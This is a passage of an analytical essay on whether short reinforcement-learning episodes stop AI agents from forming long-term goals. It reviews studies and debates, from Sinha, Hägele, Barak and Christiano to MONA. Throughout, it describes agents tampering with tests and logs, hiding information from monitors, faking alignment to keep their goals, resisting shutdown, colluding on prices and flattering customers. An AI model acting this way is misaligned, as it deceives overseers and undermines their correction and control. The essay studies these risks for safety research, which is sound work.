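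The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a correct total fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. At a constant 99 per cent accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although the smaller ones had all the knowledge the task required.

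Accuracy fell as the runs went on, so Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to find out why. When they made the whole history correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the lower accuracy at turn 100 fell. They call this effect self-conditioning, and making the models larger did not remove it. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and more errors are a plausible continuation of a history full of errors.

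Reasoning models didn't have this problem. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the models to try to complete the task instead of producing a likely continuation of the text. If so, training on short episodes removed a cause of failure in long ones. They also suggest that the models may approach each turn afresh because the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting earlier history also helped models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation.

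They then tested how many additions reasoning models could do in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even the largest open models they tested managed no more than six. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these figures are mainly evidence of how fast execution can improve.

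Adding numbers is far simpler than most work. Because a model can add them in any order, the single-turn version doesn't strictly need thousands of sequential steps. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including ALFWorld and WebShop. But they deliberately supplied the plan, so a model could do well without keeping track of any goal between turns.

### From near goals to distant ones

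In some cases, a policy trained only on nearby goals will provably reach distant ones. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that choose actions to reach a given goal, such as a location. They call a policy planning-invariant if it takes the same action when aiming for a distant goal as when aiming for a waypoint on the best route to it.

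Suppose a robot always takes the best route to any point within 10 metres, wherever it starts. If its policy is planning-invariant, it heads for a goal 20 metres away exactly as it would for the halfway point, which it can already reach. From there, the goal is only 10 metres away. The same reasoning extends its range to 40 metres, then 80, and so on. One way to get this property is to have the policy follow a learned measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality:

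d(start, goal) ≤ d(start, waypoint) + d(waypoint, goal)

The proof requires the policy to handle short trips well from every starting point. If the robot never trained on stairs, and the route to a distant goal includes stairs, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will get there. Planning invariance also isn't enough by itself. A policy that acts at random is planning-invariant because it ignores the goal, but it fails to reach both near and distant goals.

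Real policies lose some reliability each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues measured η, the share of the success rate that remains after each doubling. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for a method built around the triangle inequality and about 0.5 for some more standard methods. After three doublings, the first would keep about 51 per cent of its original success rate and the others about 13 per cent. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods generalised partly to the longer distances, but none did so perfectly, and both the training method and the network design affected the results. They found similar differences in a winding maze and with a simulated humanoid, at distances of up to 50 metres.

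Myers and colleagues leave language agents to future work, and such agents would struggle to meet the requirement of succeeding from every starting point. Three months into a software project, an agent works with code that reflects hundreds of its own decisions, and it may never have seen anything similar in a 77-minute repair. A developer could give the agent practice with late-stage situations, without running a three-month episode, by starting short episodes from the middle of long projects.

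Such training could teach an agent to work towards a distant goal it is given. The robot receives its goal as an input at every step, so it doesn't need to remember the goal or care about it. If the developer replaced the goal halfway, the same policy would head for the new one. The fourth premise could therefore fail for assigned goals but still hold for the agent's own goals.

### Inconsistent errors and stable goals

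A more direct attempt to find out whether models pursue unintended goals is to look at how they fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same question or task and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias, while one that picks a different wrong answer each time has mostly variance. The study's main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

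error-incoherence = variance / error

It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors vary but its average result is correct.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs scored by unit tests, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each.

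In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. These questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although average accuracy was about the same. But telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts also reduced it, because random differences cancel out.

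In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

One experiment comes close to training on short spans and testing on long ones. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate single steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. They then had each model take many steps in a row, each starting where the last one ended. Error-incoherence rose as the runs went on, until the smaller models could no longer follow the correct path and stalled. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the goal before they could reach it reliably. The models learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would produce the same result.

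The study concludes that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, except when developers reward the wrong thing. In those cases, bias towards the badly chosen reward could dominate, because a more capable model would pursue it more accurately.

The measure doesn't support such a broad conclusion. In the software tasks, each test is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a model passes a test in 90 per cent of attempts, its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. If it passes in 10 per cent, its squared bias is 0.81 and its variance is still 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.1. The more reliable model gets the worse score because its rare failures are exceptions to its usual behaviour. This makes the comparison between large and small models hard to interpret, but it can't easily explain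 why longer attempts had higher error-incoherence, since their average scores were about the same as those of shorter ones.

Inconsistent results also don't imply that an agent lacks a stable goal. An agent trying to avoid being shut down might copy its files to another machine in one run, argue with the operator in the next, and stall in a third. And a model can fail the same way each time without pursuing any goal, for example because it always confuses two similar functions. The measure doesn't track goals within a run either. If an agent picked a different goal in each run and then pursued it for a week, its results would be inconsistent across runs even though each run was coherent.

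In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the study switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. One of the researchers replied in the comments that calling the measure "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment.

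In another reply, the research team defended the main finding, calling the link between task length and inconsistent errors extremely robust and the effect of model size complex. They also argued that developers are working to reduce the total error, not to change how much of it comes from bias. An agent that schemed against its developers would show up as bias, they said, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. But that would be true only if the agent acted on its goal during the tests, because one that behaved well until deployment would make no such errors for the study to measure.

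*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the result of the comparison within questions. On many questions, a long argument can plausibly lead to more of the possible answers than a short one can. Attempts that happen to run long would then end in more varied answers because of the question, regardless of the model. To test this, researchers would need questions where long and short arguments can justify the same range of answers.

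### A year in a simulated business

In Vending-Bench 2, an agent works on a single task for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, a run takes many millions of tokens, and each model's score is the average of five runs. The second version adds difficulties such as suppliers who try to exploit the agent.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an August test by Andon Labs, which created the benchmark. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182. This can't be compared with scores from the ordinary version, where the agent has no rivals, but finishing ahead after a year of competition suggests much better coherence than Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed when it tried to contact the FBI.

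The models also began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Its actions were inconsistent with its promises, but undercutting rivals who are keeping their prices up is a sensible way to pursue profit. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has dropped a goal or is pursuing another one.

The early failures may have partly resembled self-conditioning. Once an agent wrongly records that an order has arrived, the error stays in its history and guides later decisions. Agents in real shops had a different problem. Andon Labs reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* that its deployed agents used tools well and handled small tasks, but struggled with long-term planning and regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. One offered customers credit on terms so generous that they amounted to very cheap loans. None of the agents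 made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

The agents may have been unable to keep pursuing a long-term goal. Alternatively, a steady tendency to please whoever they were talking to, perhaps learned from short conversations during training, may have kept overriding their instructions. In that case, something learned in short episodes did persist through months of deployment, though it wasn't the goal the company had assigned. Andon Labs' observations fit both explanations. The agents were built on models that are now more than a year old.

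Long simulated runs are fairly good evidence that competence can extend past the training horizon. The runs last many millions of tokens, while the longest reported training context is Kimi K3's 1 million, though training with compaction or at other developers may have covered more. The runs are much weaker evidence about lasting goals, because the instruction to make money comes from outside the agent, which can consult it throughout.

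### The missing experiment

Competence therefore extends at least some way beyond the training horizon. How far depends on whether errors build up and whether training covered the situations that arise late in a long task. It is not yet known whether a goal of the agent's own also extends beyond that horizon. A direct test of the fourth premise would need to vary the length of the training episodes while keeping everything else the same, and none of these studies did that.

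Such a test could use a simulated business. Researchers would train copies of one model to maximise the final balance, in episodes of 10, 100 or 1,000 steps, then test them all on runs of up to 10,000 steps. Several things would have to match:

- **Starting points.** Short episodes should begin at random points in the year. Otherwise, the agents trained on them would never see a mature business.
- **Amount of training.** If every group writes the same number of tokens, the 10-step group gets 100 times as many final scores as the 1,000-step group. The researchers would also need a comparison with equal numbers of episodes.
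- **Short-run skill.** They should compare versions of the agents that do equally well over 10 steps, so that any difference in longer runs doesn't come from general ability.

To measure competence, researchers could stop the same runs at several lengths and repeat each many times. This would show whether the failure rate rises within a task, which Zhao says existing data can't show.

To measure how far ahead the agents look, the researchers could offer investments that cost money now and pay off after 5, 50, 500 or 5,000 steps, without saying when they will judge the business. If the 10-step agents reject every investment that takes more than 10 steps to pay off, they pursue profit only as far ahead as they were trained to, as the fourth premise implies. If they accept investments with a 500-step delay, they pursue it 50 times further ahead. A model might accept these before any reinforcement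 learning because it has read about how businesses work, so the researchers would need to compare its choices before and after training. They could also train a second group of agents on 1,000-step episodes but credit each action only with rewards from the next 10 steps. This group's choices would show whether the length of the episode or the credit horizon matters.

The agents might still just be following instructions well, so the researchers would also need to change the instructions halfway through a run, for example by telling each agent to stop seeking profit and wind the business down. An agent that complies was probably pursuing profit because someone asked it to. If agents secretly keep trading instead, and do so more often after training on longer episodes, the longer training has probably given them a more lasting goal of their own.

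Researchers outside frontier laboratories could run the experiment. For a model with 8 billion parameters writing 430 tokens per step, 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, not counting attention and the text the agent reads. That is less than 1/30,000 of Ord's estimate for pre-training a model from the time of o3. But a small model might not form lasting goals under any training, so a negative result would be weak evidence about larger models.

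## Whether short training episodes keep agents from forming long-term goals

The dispute over long-term goals will rest mostly on arguments about how training works until someone varies the length of training episodes and measures how far ahead the resulting agents look. In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a detailed case that short training restrains agents' goals, and the replies contain many of the objections that still matter.

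### Barak and Edelman's case

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a program that meets a specification. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

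Barak and Edelman accept that someone may build an AI system with long-term goals. But to take control from people, that system would have to beat people who have powerful short-term AI systems working for them. It could do so only if long-term goals made it much more powerful, which they doubt.

One reason to doubt that developers will train agents over very long episodes is that success, and with it any useful training signal, can become exponentially rarer as episodes lengthen. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, could go back to an earlier position and try another move, but an agent in the real world can't. Some researchers therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, even if those systems will act over long periods once deployed.

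This argument has become somewhat weaker since 2022. Pre-trained models now succeed at many long tasks before reinforcement learning starts, and a software agent can restart from a saved copy of the code, much as AlphaZero could return to a board position. The argument still applies to actions that nobody can undo or repeat cheaply, such as launching a product.

Barak and Edelman also doubt that a system would learn much on the job. They estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens a year, whereas a future AI system might train on a trillion, the equivalent of 500,000 years of work (the essay mistakenly says 5 million). Either way, they expect training to determine most of what the system can do.

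A system trained on short tasks might still end up pursuing long-term goals. To answer this worry, Barak and Edelman imagine a software agent that earns a reward when its code passes a set of tests. Once deployed, the agent also writes the tests for its future work. It could write a faulty test, accept a low reward on the current task, and collect high rewards on later ones. Barak and Edelman consider the worry unfounded because training maximises the reward for each task separately.

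Short training episodes keep agents from forming long-term goals only if the developer keeps the tasks separate during training. Suppose a faulty test lowers an agent's score by 1 point on the current task but raises it by 0.4 points on each of the next ten. If all eleven tasks form one episode with a single total, the net gain is 3 points, and the training update makes the faulty test more likely.

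### What a short reward does to longer goals

The third premise of the short-episode argument is that training selects for coherence only within the span it rewards. The software agent fits that premise, but Barak and Edelman go further and model a trained system as a maximiser of its training objective. Reward depends only on what an agent does, so it can't establish that the agent is such a maximiser. As with Carlsmith's coin-collecting model, an agent that passes tests to stay in service for years can earn the same reward as one whose only goal is to pass them.

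Whether a reward penalises a longer-term goal depends on what the goal makes the agent do during the episode. The table gives examples for a software agent that completes about one repair an hour.

| What the agent does | Reward in one-hour episodes | Reward in month-long episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Spends 20 minutes on a tool that saves 5 minutes on each later repair | Lower | Higher |
| Leaves notes for agents that will work after the episode | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
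| Does good work so that people keep using it | The same | The same |

Training may be slow to remove a habit that lowers the pass rate only slightly. If leaving notes cuts the pass rate from 60 to 57 per cent, the difference reaches twice its standard error after about 2,200 attempts with notes and as many without. An agent could also leave notes only when it had time to spare, which would not lower its pass rate.

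The third premise is therefore true in a limited sense. Rewarding an agent over short episodes does not directly support goals that extend beyond the episode. However, training removes only behaviour that lowers reward, so a long-term goal may survive if it produces no such behaviour.

In *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*, Barak asked how an agent would acquire long-term goals in the first place. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, answered with a comparison to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced people with many preferences unrelated to it. Selecting for short-term success might likewise produce an agent that treats that success as a means to its own ends. The comparison is good evidence that learned goals can differ from what selection favoured, but weaker evidence that they can extend over much longer periods, because the reproductive success that evolution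 selected for already took decades. Barak called it a "very interesting technical question" whether a long-term planner could emerge from short-term training.

### When agents game the short-term measure

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that AI systems would probably be better at short, well-defined tasks than at long-term strategy. But he described two ways training for such tasks could still produce long-term goals.

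In his first example, a business wants an agent to write good code. The business could have someone read and judge the code and the agent's explanation, or it could run the code and see how users respond in the first hour. Running the code usually reveals more, especially if the agent knows more than the people judging its work. But it also rewards the agent for covering up faults, tampering with logs or faking user reports.

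The business may discover some of this tampering months later and train the agent on those cases as examples of what not to do. The agent might learn not to tamper, or it might learn only to avoid tampering that people would later catch, which gives it a reason to care about events long after the task. In the second case, the developer has lengthened the credit horizon even though the episodes are no longer than before.

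Even when there is no misbehaviour to correct, a developer could also score a one-hour episode immediately with its best guess, then revise the score as later results came in. Training would stay fast, and the agent would get better at planning. The short-episode argument therefore holds only if developers limit how late they revise rewards, as well as how long episodes last.

Christiano also imagines a population in which 5 per cent of AI systems have long-term goals and 95 per cent have short-term ones. Suppose the short-term systems tamper whenever they can, and each round of late checks removes 90 per cent of them but none of the long-term ones. The long-term share rises from 5 to 34 per cent after one round and to 84 per cent after two. These removal rates are illustrative, and training adjusts one model instead of choosing among many. The checks would also leave in place any system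 that never tampers. Whether training produces honesty or more careful cheating depends on which is easier for the model to learn, and Christiano's argument doesn't show which is easier.

Edelman, replying as benedelman, objected that this scenario requires businesses to ignore the problem. He argued that they would do so only if agents hid their tampering almost perfectly, or if companies relied on risky feedback because their competitors did. He thought a misaligned agent was more like a dishonest employee than pollution, because much of the harm would fall on the business that used it.

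Christiano agreed that tampering would probably affect profits, but he worried that companies could quickly train away any problem common enough to cost them money, and that this could teach the agent to avoid detection. He guessed there was a 40 per cent chance that tampering would seriously reduce the usefulness of AI if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022. The chance of tampering also leading to long-term goals would be lower.

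### Long-term goals that earn short-term reward

Christiano's second argument starts with an agent that has a long-term goal and understands that it is in training. A low score might lead training to change the goal, so the agent has a reason to score well. A very wide range of long-term goals would give it this reason, whereas the only short-term goals that reliably produce high scores are close to wanting the score itself. Training on short tasks could therefore lead to either kind of goal. Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 25 per cent that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

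However, the number of goals that would work is weak evidence about which one the model will learn. The pre-trained model may already be close to one simple goal, such as doing what the user asked, and far from a million others that would earn the same score.

Edelman found the scenario speculative but plausible, and gave several reasons to doubt it. An agent with a long-term goal has to work out, within an episode, that a high score serves that goal. An agent that just wants to do the task can improve through training across many episodes, and Edelman expected that training to give better results. He also suggested that if a system had a separate component for its goals, developers might be able to discourage long-term ones directly. Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, asked what that would involve and whether Edelman meant a built-in component like the one AlphaZero uses to evaluate positions.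 Developers don't build language-model agents with a separate component for goals, so it is hard to see how they could use this approach today.

Edelman's last objection was that this kind of deception would have to happen "all the time" for long-term AI systems to dominate. Christiano agreed that occasional deception would be much less dangerous, but said developers might not be able to tell deceptive systems from others. If the systems that wanted high scores kept tampering, developers who chose whatever worked best in practice might end up choosing deceptive ones.

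Short-term goals might not be safe either. In a thread collected in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, Sam Marks imagines a system that has learned to write business plans by imitating human ones. Its only goal is to make a certain number in its computer's memory small before the current episode ends. If ordinary business success gave it enough resources to take over the computer immediately, it might do so, though it wouldn't spend months planning a takeover, because its goal doesn't extend to later episodes. Edelman asked why a system that could predict this opportunity wouldn't include it in its earlier plans. Marks answered that the system's goal concerns only the number's value during the current episode.

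If Marks is right, short-term goals protect people from an agent secretly building up power over a long time, but not from one that already has the power to act. People's safety then depends on how much access they give the agent.

### What the 2022 discussion expected of 2026

Barak suggested in the same discussion that the methods of the time were "almost in direct contradiction" to long-term goals. He said that, roughly, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 100 billion updates, so developers must be able to evaluate the objective for each update on a short input and output. Later training methods have avoided this problem by pre-training on short objectives and using long episodes only afterwards. CompactionRL, for example, needed only 100 updates on long episodes.

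Another commenter asked whether Barak was predicting that AI systems in 2026 would be unable to work mostly on their own for long periods in varied environments, and offered to bet on it. Barak made the narrower forecast that any such system would consist of parts that made progress people could understand in the short term. A self-driving car might get from New York to Los Angeles by completing many short trips, but its developers wouldn't train it by repeatedly sending it out and rewarding it only if it reached Los Angeles. The other commenter expected at least some training on the final result for systems that ran for more than about 100,000 consecutive steps of computation (a language model produces one token per step).

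Long autonomous runs had arrived by 2026, at least for work on computers. Kimi had reported its 48-hour chip-design run, and OpenAI had described a model that sometimes worked for more than a day. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that, in March 2026, public models with good supporting software would succeed half the time on easy-to-check software tasks that take a person between a month and several years. Its estimate for 90 per cent reliability is much shorter. Like METR's time horizons, these figures measure how long a skilled person would take, not how long the model runs.

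Barak's forecast about training was wrong for software repair. Developers now reward agents only for the final result after as many as 200 tool calls, which is a small version of rewarding the car only when it reaches Los Angeles. It is not publicly known whether anyone does this for projects that take days. Barak was closer to right that the parts would be understandable, since coding agents still mostly read files, edit them and run tests. The success of long runs doesn't settle whether these systems have at least some long-term goals, as the commenter also expected.

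### Whether episodes will reach a month or a year

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind is optimistic partly because he doesn't expect very long training episodes. In his June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he predicted that developers won't use reinforcement learning over year-long attempts, and that it will perhaps run "over a week or a month at most". The show's summary instead describes training as already running "over a week at most", but neither figure is a measurement. A note in the transcript dates his remarks to before the third version of Anthropic's safety policy, so he was speaking before late February.

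Shah agrees that it would be easy for developers to accidentally train a model to deceive them. By default, he expects such a model to look for ways to get a high score within the time span used in its training, such as a week. He thinks a plan to take over the world needs a much longer-term goal. He knows of no argument that rules out deception learned on short tasks carrying over to long ones, but he doesn't treat that as the likely outcome.

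At K3's speed on the astrophysics project, 20 to 40 times that of a person, a week-long episode would contain between 1.6 and 3.2 years of skilled human work. An agent could learn to carry out very large plans in that time. But if it cared only about the result at the end of the week, it would have no reason to resist a shutdown planned for the week after. The clock time of an episode therefore affects which threats an agent has a reason to resist, while the amount of skilled human work it contains affects how complicated the agent's plans can be.

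Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* gives a reason to doubt that an agent trained on week-long episodes will care only about results within the week. Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, even though training doesn't directly reward anything that happens after it ends. This is plausible partly because an agent trained on month-long episodes has to learn to weigh distant results, and extending its concern from one month to two seems a smaller change than extending it from a minute to a month. Like Shah's prediction, this depends on how goals generalise, which researchers haven't measured directly.

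Carlsmith also points out that developers can use short episodes to produce long-term aims. For example, in an episode lasting minutes, they could show a model two business strategies and reward it for choosing the one that experts think will lead to higher profits in ten years. The model might learn to predict the experts' judgement or to care about profits in ten years, and either would earn the reward.

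In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, expects developers to train on much longer tasks because AI systems that can influence the world over long periods, such as an AI chief executive, have a lot of commercial value. Doing such work well often requires gaining resources and influence, so the training would reward both. He expects enough of this training to produce a coherent agent that pursues long-term goals. In his view, most such agents would want to fake good behaviour to keep their goals, and once an agent did this, rewards for outcomes would put no further pressure on its goals.

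Hubinger distinguishes this from current training. He thinks relatively small amounts of reinforcement learning mostly bring out a character that the pre-trained model can already play. In early 2024, he estimated a 20 to 25 per cent chance that misalignment from long-horizon training would be catastrophic, his highest estimate for the three routes he considered. In November 2025, he still considered it the most concerning route, but wrote that developers had not yet done much training of this kind.

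He and Shah therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Both think the most dangerous kind of goal would probably need longer training than developers use now, and a risk of 20 to 25 per cent is compatible with Shah's view that catastrophe is plausible but not the default. They differ more clearly on whether training will become that long.

The possibility of training in simulation supports Hubinger's view. He gives Vending-Bench as an example of a task that would reward gathering resources and self-preservation if developers trained on it. A run takes hours rather than months, so developers could train on simulated years well within Shah's limit of a week or a month. It is uncertain whether an agent trained this way would care about a real year or only about the end of the simulation.

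Barak thought economics would keep training episodes short. He argued that if the benefits of a longer horizon shrink quickly while the cost rises quickly, then "for a long time" the most economical horizon could be far shorter than the one needed to plan a world takeover. He and Edelman expected the benefits to shrink because distant events are hard to predict, however intelligent the forecaster. As evidence, they cited Swedish army tests on which chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much.

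Christiano replied that a test score leaves out experience and many other abilities, and that companies don't always choose the best person. Edelman accepted that this might be the weakest point in the essay. An AI manager also doesn't have to be better than human managers to be worth training. Many companies would want one that ran a shop as well as an average manager for a tenth of the cost.

### Keeping the credit horizon short on purpose

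The limits in the short-episode argument come from cost, so they may disappear as training gets cheaper. A developer can instead choose a short credit horizon for safety. *MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this and still train agents on tasks with many steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting, the action at step t gets credit for all the rewards that follow:

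r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

Under MONA, it gets credit only for the immediate reward and for an overseer's approval, a_t:

r_t + a_t

The overseer supplies the foresight by judging how useful the action is likely to be later. David Lindner, who worked on the method, explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the immediate reward for an intermediate step is often zero, because the step hasn't achieved the outcome yet. The agent learns from the overseer's approval whether the step was good.

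Suppose an agent first writes tests and then writes code to pass them. The code passes 95 per cent of the time if the tests are trivial and 60 per cent of the time if they are thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the first step credit for the final pass, so it favours trivial tests. Under MONA, an overseer reads the tests before anyone runs the code. If the overseer scores the thorough tests 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.3, training favours thorough tests. The approval has to be a prediction, because if the overseer waited for the result and approved whichever tests the code had passed, the agent would again have an incentive to write trivial tests.

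Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three similar settings. In two of them, a language model worked in two steps and could cheat by writing tests that were easy to pass or by hiding information in the first step for use in the second. In the third, an agent in a simple grid world could interfere with the sensor that monitored it. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to multi-step cheating, and MONA prevented it without the overseer having to recognise it. These tests are small, and two steps is far fewer than the hundreds in a software repair.

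Lindner says that MONA doesn't prevent all bad behaviour. Within a single step, the agent still has an incentive to win approval by bad means, such as writing a persuasive but false explanation. Longer steps make this risk greater. One tool call leaves little room for a scheme, but if a step is a day's work, the agent could set up and complete one before the overseer judges anything.

Carlsmith's point about short episodes also applies to MONA. The overseer approves actions because they seem likely to have good long-term effects, so an agent might come to value those effects for their own sake. MONA removes the direct reward for a plan whose benefits come several steps later, but it doesn't determine what goal the agent learns. Its design makes the third premise of the short-episode argument true, but the fourth premise, that coherence won't extend far beyond the rewarded span, is as uncertain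 as before.

The method's drawback is that an agent can't learn from outcomes the overseer fails to foresee. Suppose an unusual program design raises the chance of success from 50 to 70 per cent, but looks no better to the overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning could detect the difference from about 46 attempts of each kind. MONA would give the better design no extra credit, however many attempts the agent made, unless the overseer studied the results and judged later attempts differently.

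How much performance developers lose by using MONA depends on the task. If the outcome takes a year, they can't repeat ordinary training often enough to benefit much from it, so they lose little by using MONA instead. If an episode takes an hour and a program can score it, ordinary training is cheap and may find strategies that no overseer would have approved. As computing, simulators and faster agents make long episodes cheaper, more tasks will resemble the second case, and developers who keep the credit horizon short will give up performance that competitors can get.
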